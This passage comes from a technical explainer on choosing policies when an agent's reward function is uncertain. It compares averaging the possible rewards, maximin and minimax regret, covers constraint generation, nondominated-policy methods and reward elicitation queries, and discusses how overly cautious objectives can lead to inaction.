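ValueWalk is still slow on larger problems. On three standard control tasks, including Lunar Lander, it took 2 to 19 hours, while a faster method that approximates the posterior took 1 to 5 minutes. But ValueWalk reached near-expert performance with fewer demonstrations. The faster method's posterior was also overconfident on the small grid, where it gave almost no probability to the true rewards of the goal and of a dangerous square.

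The approach fits best when there are as many unknown rewards as values. In the navigation task of Mindermann and colleagues, 100 cells and 4 directions make 400 values, but the reward function has only 20 unknown weights. Almost any 400 values the program proposed would imply rewards that no choice of those 20 weights could produce. When a designer compares a few linear reward functions, storing the policies and scoring them again is simpler.

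## Finding one policy for a whole set of possible reward functions

When the questions stop, several reward functions usually remain possible, but the agent can follow only one policy. Suppose the program still assigns equal probability to n = 0 and n = 3, where n is the number of dollars Alice would pay to avoid a night flight. The agent has to buy either a nonstop night flight for 6 dollars or a nonstop day flight for 8. It can aim for the highest expected reward or limit how badly the purchase might turn out. The first aim takes little extra computation, but the second can take a lot.

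### Planning with the average reward function

If the aim is the highest expected reward and no more answers will come, the program needs to plan only once. It averages the possible reward functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and finds the best policy for the result. For linear rewards, one line shows why this works:

expected value of a policy = average of (weights · feature counts) = (average weights) · feature counts

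A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of its feature counts. Those counts are the same whichever reward function is true, so only the weights need averaging. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) adapts an older proof that also covers nonlinear rewards, where the reward is averaged separately for each state. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the optimal policy for the average reward also minimises expected regret.

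For Alice, the average of n is 1.5. The night flight scores −7.5 and the day flight −8, so the agent buys the night flight. If n is 3, she loses a dollar, which makes the expected regret 50 cents. The day flight would have an expected regret of a dollar, because she would lose 2 dollars if n is 0.

The average depends on the scale of each reward function, even though scale has no effect on the resulting behaviour. Suppose the program writes the function for n = 3 with weights ten times as large, −10 per dollar and −30 for a night flight. The average weights are then −5.5 and −15, and the day flight wins, −44 to −48. Fixing the price weight at −1 in every function prevents this, but it assumes that a dollar matters equally to Alice in both cases.

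The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports another objection, which Choi and Kim raised about learning from an expert's behaviour. The average can include many reward functions that don't fit what the expert did, so the resulting policy may not fit it either. Averaging can also favour behaviour that isn't the best under any of the possible functions. Suppose one function scores three routes 10, 0 and 6, and another scores them 0, 10 and 6. If both are equally likely, the third route has the best average. That is a reasonable compromise if the agent has to act now, but if it could first ask which function is right, it would get 10 instead of 6.

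*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that maximising expected reward may not be enough where safety is critical. It proposes looking for a policy that comes close to the best achievable value with high probability. If the required probability is 95%, the policy may still do badly under reward functions that together have a 5% chance of being true, whereas worst-case methods allow no such exceptions.

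### Two worst-case aims

A maximin policy has the highest guaranteed value. To find it, the program works out the lowest value each policy could have under any possible reward function, and picks the policy for which this is highest. A minimax-regret policy limits the loss from not knowing the true reward function:

maximin: choose the policy with the highest minimum value

minimax regret: choose the policy with the lowest maximum of (best achievable value − value of this policy)

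Both extremes are taken over all the reward functions still possible. In an invented example, policy A earns r₁, between 0 and 10, policy B earns r₂, between 4 and 6, and any combination of the two values is possible.

| The agent's choice | Lowest value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 6 |
| Always B | 4 | 6 |
| A or B with equal probability | 2 | 3 |

Maximin picks B because it guarantees 4 points. But if r₁ is 10 and r₂ is 4, the agent misses out on 6 points. Always following A risks the same loss, since r₁ could be 0 and r₂ could be 6. Choosing between A and B with a fair coin halves the expected loss in both cases, and changing the odds would make one of them worse, so the minimax regret is 3. This figure is an average over the coin toss, and the agent can still miss out on 6 points on a single toss.

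Asking whether r₁ is at least 5 cuts the minimax regret to 6/7, or about 0.86, whatever the answer. If the answer is yes, the agent should follow A with probability 6/7. The worst cases are then r₁ = 10 with r₂ = 4, where it loses 6 points one time in seven, and r₁ = 5 with r₂ = 6, where it loses 1 point six times in seven. If the answer is no, the agent should follow A with probability 1/7. Asking whether r₂ is at least 5 would reduce the minimax regret only to about 2.7, because r₂ was not very uncertain to begin with.

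In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2009) argue for regret over maximin because regret penalises a policy only where another policy would have done better. Maximin also gives weight to reward functions under which every policy does badly, even though the agent cannot avoid a bad result under those functions.

### Computing minimax regret

Regan and Boutilier describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is the sum of each frequency times its reward, so the frequencies work like feature counts. The program has to find frequencies that keep regret low for every possible reward function and against every rival policy. There are infinitely many of these conditions, but usually only a few affect the solution.

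Their method, constraint generation, finds those few. It alternates between a planner that minimizes regret and an imaginary opponent that picks the reward function and rival policy that maximize it. Suppose the program in the example above starts with only one case, r₁ = 10 and r₂ = 4.

1. The planner always follows A, which has no regret in this case.
2. The opponent picks r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 6, with B as the rival, and regret rises to 6.
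3. The program adds this case. The planner now has to do well in both, so it mixes A and B evenly, with a regret of 3.
4. The opponent can't push regret above 3, so the program stops.

The planner's step is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The opponent's step is a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be 0 or 1. It needs one such variable for each state-action pair, indicating whether the rival takes that action in that state. This step accounts for most of the computing time. Regan and Boutilier could compute exact answers only for small problems. Letting the variables take fractional values was much faster, and the error in minimax regret averaged well under 10%. The approximation may not find the opponent's best move, so the true minimax regret may be higher than the computed figure.

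The opponent's step is hard because a policy's value is linear in the rewards, while the best achievable value is the maximum of many linear functions. Regret, the difference between the two, can therefore have many separate peaks at the corners of the set of possible rewards. If 50 rewards each have an upper and a lower limit, the set has 2⁵⁰ corners, or about a million billion.

Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that finding a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard when rewards are uncertain, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (Song and Marrero, 2026) restates this result and proves a related one for uncertain transition probabilities, where even checking whether a given policy can exceed a regret limit is NP-hard. These results concern the hardest cases, and many practical problems may be easier.

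Maximin takes less computation than minimax regret. If each reward has its own upper and lower limit, the program can set every reward to its lower limit and plan once. Minimax regret becomes easier to compute if the program has a list of possible reward functions, such as 100 samples from the posterior, instead of a continuous range. It plans once for each function to find the best achievable value, then solves one linear program to find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret over the list. The guarantee covers only the functions on the list, and the policy may have to choose some actions at random.

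If the policy can't make random choices, finding the best one can be hard even when the possible reward functions are given as a list. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the best single policy for a list of environments, which may differ in their transitions as well as their rewards, is NP-hard. The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a planning problem. The puzzle is to decide whether variables can be made true or false so that every condition in a list holds. In the planning problem, the agent picks true or false in one state per variable, and each condition becomes an environment that gives a reward only if the agent's choices satisfy it. A policy with no regret in any environment is a solution to the puzzle.

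The KAPS algorithm searches through groups of policies and discards a group when every policy in it must have more regret than a policy already found. With a limit of five minutes per problem, it proved that its policy was the best possible on 9 of 13 test problems, compared with 3 for an integer program.

These tests also show how much planning for the average increases worst-case regret. In three maintenance problems where only the costs were uncertain, worst-case regret was 4% to 8% above the minimum. In a taxi problem with uncertain passenger behaviour, it was 35.4, compared with a minimum of 12.5. The program had to average the transition probabilities in that problem, so the one-line argument for planning with the average doesn't apply.

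### Asking about the rewards that matter

Regan and Boutilier use minimax regret to choose questions as well as policies. They use bound queries, in which the user says whether the reward for an action in a state is at least b. A simple rule is to pick the reward with the widest range of possible values and use the midpoint as b. Their preferred rule multiplies the width of each range by how often the current minimax-regret policy or the opponent's policy takes that action in that state. A reward that neither policy ever collects can't change the regret between them, so this rule skips it.

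In tests on 20 random problems, each with 10 states, 5 actions and 50 unknown rewards, the preferred rule reduced minimax regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. The agent was already close to optimal after fewer than 50 questions, and the program needed the rest to prove it.

At the end, the ranges of possible rewards still had 67.8% of their original total width. The simpler rule reduced this to 15.6%, but regret fell more slowly. Most of the information it produced about the rewards did not affect which policy was best.

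A larger test, with 900 pairs of states and actions, was to divide computing resources between two servers as demand changed. Minimax regret fell almost to zero after about 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the pairs. When the program planned by maximin and otherwise followed the same rule, its questions covered 68% of the pairs and regret fell more slowly. In this application, a human designer might not have to answer the questions, since each server would find the answers by running its own simulations.

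The simulated answers in these tests were always correct. Each answer permanently narrows a range, so a single mistake can exclude the true reward, as it can with half-spaces. Regan and Boutilier suggest handling an answer of "I'm not sure" by assuming the reward is close to b, but they leave wrong answers to future work.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* raises two further problems with minimax regret. It measures how good the program's current policy is, but it doesn't limit in advance how many questions are needed to reach a target. Low regret for one set of available policies also doesn't generally carry over to another set. For example, minimax regret in Alice's training environment is zero before the first question, but the program can't tell which ticket to buy next time. The paper shows that a regret guarantee can carry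 over if the program calculates regret over all possible directions of the weights instead of over the available policies. But the program then has to learn the weights accurately, so it can no longer save work by ignoring rewards that don't matter.

### One region of reward functions for each policy

A program can calculate regret faster by first finding which policies could be best. Suppose the delivery robot loses 1 point for every step and g more for every step on grass. It can now also cut across a lawn, which takes 8 steps, 7 of them on grass. Trying the gate takes 10 steps on average, 2 of them on grass, and the path takes 11, none of them on grass.

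| Grass penalty g | Best policy | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Lawn | −8 − 7g |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | Gate | −10 − 2g |
| Above 0.5 | Path | −11 |

All three policies are nondominated, meaning each is optimal for at least one possible reward function. A 12-step detour that avoids the grass would be dominated, because the path is always better. With one unknown weight, each nondominated policy is optimal over its own interval of values. With two unknown weights, the region where it is optimal is a polygon, and with more, it is a higher-dimensional region with flat sides.

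The opponent's best rival is always a nondominated policy, since it has to be optimal for the reward function the opponent picks. If the program has a list of these policies, it can solve a small linear program for each one, instead of the integer program, to find the rewards that favour that policy most. In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010), this took about a tenth as long as the integer program in tests on very small problems.

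The list can be long. With 10 states and 5 actions there are 5¹⁰ policies that don't choose at random, or about 9.8 million, and this is the ceiling on how many such policies can be nondominated. The actual number depends mainly on how many parts of the reward are unknown. Regan and Boutilier measured it in random problems with 64 states:

| Unknown reward values | Average number of nondominated policies | Average time to find them all |
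|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The tasks of Mindermann and colleagues have 20 unknown weights, so a complete list could be far out of reach.

To find the policies, Regan and Boutilier adapted the witness algorithm, which starts a list with the best policy for an arbitrary reward function. For each policy on the list, the algorithm tests every change that takes a different action in one state and follows the old policy afterwards. A linear program looks for a "witness", a possible reward function under which the changed policy beats every policy on the list. If there is one, the algorithm plans for that reward function and adds the resulting policy to the list. When no change has a witness, the list is complete, because any policy that isn't optimal for a given reward function can be improved by changing a single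 action.

The program can also stop early. Regan and Boutilier had it work first on the policies that had improved the list most. In problems with 256 states and 6 unknown reward values, 500 policies were enough to bring the error in minimax regret below 2%. Finding them took under two hours on average, but the program can do this once before the designer arrives. Calculating minimax regret with the finished list took less than half a second.

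If some policy on a partial list is always within ε of the best achievable value, whatever the true rewards are, then the policy the program chooses has a worst-case regret at most 2ε above the minimum. The random pool of 100 reward functions that Mindermann and colleagues used has no such guarantee. The witness algorithm searches for the rare behaviours that such a pool tends to miss, but it needs far more computation per policy.

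*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2011) gives an algorithm that moves directly from region to region. A policy is optimal if no single change of action would improve it. Each of these conditions is a linear inequality in the rewards, and together they define the policy's region. The algorithm plans for a reward function just beyond each side of the region and adds the resulting policy if it is new. In the park, it could start with a grass penalty of 0.2, find that the lawn policy is best up to 0.4, and plan just above 0.4 to find the gate policy. From there it would find the path policy just above 0.5.

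The time this takes grows in proportion to the number of nondominated policies, and faster than that in the witness algorithm, because each linear program has to compare a change with every policy found so far. Oh and Kim also wrote a quicker, approximate version that follows random straight lines through the space of reward functions and collects the policies whose regions the lines cross. The table shows how long the approximate version and the witness algorithm took to bring the error in minimax regret below 5%.

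| States | Unknown reward values | Nondominated policies | Traversal (seconds) | Witness algorithm (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 31 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| 32 | 3 | 716 | 3.25 | 108.9 |
| 64 | 3 | 1,252 | 22.0 | 356.8 |
| 64 | 4 | 10,697 | 26.1 | 243.1 |

The traversal was between 8 and 34 times as fast, but it needed a longer list. In the last row, it collected about 730 policies while the witness algorithm collected only 72, because random lines aren't chosen to find the most useful policies. A longer list slows each later calculation of regret, which matters if the program has to repeat that calculation after every answer.

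The designer's answers can shorten the list of policies. If she says that the grass penalty is above 0.45, the lawn policy can no longer be best and the program can drop it. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier's program removes policies this way during questioning and adds others where the approximation is poor.

### Leaving the choice open

So far the agent has had to choose one policy before anyone knows the true reward function. If that function will become known just before the agent starts, the program can prepare several policies and choose between them then. With both A and B ready in the earlier example, regret falls from 3 to zero once r₁ and r₂ are known.

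Lutz and colleagues study how many policies are worth preparing. In one example, a rescue team must practise its plans before it knows which roads are blocked, and can't practise a plan for every possible case. Adding a second policy reduced worst-case regret more than any later addition. The second policy eliminated regret in a power-management problem and in one where an agent had to cross a frozen lake with holes in unknown places. A program that expects one more answer from the designer could use the same approach, though the problems in the study had at most 20 possible environments.

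In other tasks the agent has to take its first step before it knows what the designer wants. Yang (2026), in *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning*, asks which first actions an agent must keep available to do as well as possible under any linear reward function. Each first action makes certain feature totals reachable. A menu is lossless if its actions can together reach every corner of the set of achievable totals. Only the corners matter because, for any reward weights, one of them is among the best totals.

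Yang's example is a delivery hub with four loading bays and two features:

| Bay | Feature totals it can lead to |
|---|---|
| a | (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 2) |
| b | (0, 2), (2, 2) |
| c | (0, 0), (0, 2) |
| d | (2, 0), (2, 2) |

The corners are (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). Keeping a and b open covers all four, and so does keeping c and d open. The total (1, 2) lies halfway between two corners, so it is never the only best total.

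Checking whether a menu loses anything is coNP-complete in general, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. With a fixed number of features, the check takes polynomial time, but finding the smallest menu is still NP-complete even with two features.

Song and Marrero's program recommends a set of actions in each state and leaves the choice among them to a person. The sets are built so that any combination of choices keeps regret below a limit under every plausible model. They applied the program to treating high blood pressure, where patients' future blood pressure and cholesterol were uncertain. With a limit of 0.03 years of life in full health, or about 11 days, it could offer a choice of treatments to 93.6% of the 32 million American adults for whom more than one treatment was permissible. When the researchers ignored this uncertainty in building the recommendations, only 0.2%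 of cases stayed within the limit. A designer who can't express a preference as a weight could still act on it by choosing from such a set, as long as the preference's effect on the true reward is within the range the program allowed for.

### When caution leads to inaction

Risk-averse planning gives up some expected reward to avoid behaviour that might be very bad. With it, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot went around the lava, but Liampas's agent stayed near its starting point in some tests. He calls this problem "blindness to success".

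Maximin readily leads to overly cautious policies. Suppose a delivery is worth anything from −2 to 10 points, and staying put is worth 0. Under maximin, the robot stays put because a delivery might lose 2 points, even though it could gain 10. Under minimax regret, the robot delivers five times out of six, with a worst-case regret of about 1.7 points.

Liampas tested two rules for the reward the cautious planner should use in each state. One takes the lowest reward among 10 or 100 samples from the posterior. Because the lowest reward can come from a different sample in each state, this rule can score a route lower than any single sample would. Suppose one sampled reward function gives two cells −5 and 5 points, and another gives them 5 and −5. A route through both earns 0 under either function, but the rule scores it at −10. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*,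 similarly criticise worst-case planning for often assuming that everything goes wrong at once, which rarely happens. They limit the number of states whose rewards or transitions can differ from the best estimate. With this limit, worst-case planning still takes polynomial time if only the rewards are uncertain.

The other rule takes the average reward and subtracts the variance multiplied by a coefficient. A coefficient of 1 worked best in Liampas's tests, with lower regret than a coefficient of 100 or either version of the worst-sample rule. The right coefficient depends on the units of reward. If a delivery earns 5 points on average with a variance of 9, a coefficient of 1 gives it a score of −4, and the robot stays where it is. Dividing all rewards by 10 reduces the average to 0.5 and the variance to 0.09, so the same delivery scores 0.41 and the robot makes it.

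A high coefficient can make a harmful action score higher than one that is good on average. With a coefficient of 100, an action certain to lose 50 points scores −50, while one that earns 5 points on average with a variance of 1 scores 5 − 100 = −95. Liampas points out this danger himself.

Another weakness of maximin is that its choice depends on where zero lies in each reward function. Suppose A and B earn 1 and 0 points under one possible function, and 5 and 7 under another. Maximin picks A, because its lowest value is 1. If the second function gave 10 points less to everything, the values would be −5 and −3, and maximin would pick B. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding a constant to a feature in every training run leaves their posterior unchanged, so the program can't infer from the designer's proxy where zero should be. One remedy is to measure rewards against a reference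 point, such as the reward of some familiar behaviour. Regret needs no reference point, because the constant cancels out when the program subtracts one value from another.

A designer could look at the trade-off between average and worst-case performance instead of choosing one. When only the rewards are uncertain, a method by Xu and Mannor finds every policy that can't be improved on one measure without losing on the other. In the example with r₁ and r₂, suppose the best estimates are 7 points for A and 5 for B. Always following B earns an estimated 5 points and guarantees 4. Each extra 10% chance of following A raises the estimate by 0.2 points and lowers the guarantee by 0.4. The designer can see this trade-off, but she still has to decide how much estimated reward to give up for a higher guarantee.

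Minimax regret isn't always the safer choice either. If the delivery might take the robot through lava, it could be worth anything from −100 to 10 points. Delivering with probability 1/11 gives the lowest worst-case regret, but few designers would accept that if it meant the same chance of losing the robot. If the policy can't choose randomly, minimax regret keeps the robot at home, as maximin does. If the designer correctly answered whether the delivery is worth more than staying home, the regret would fall to zero.
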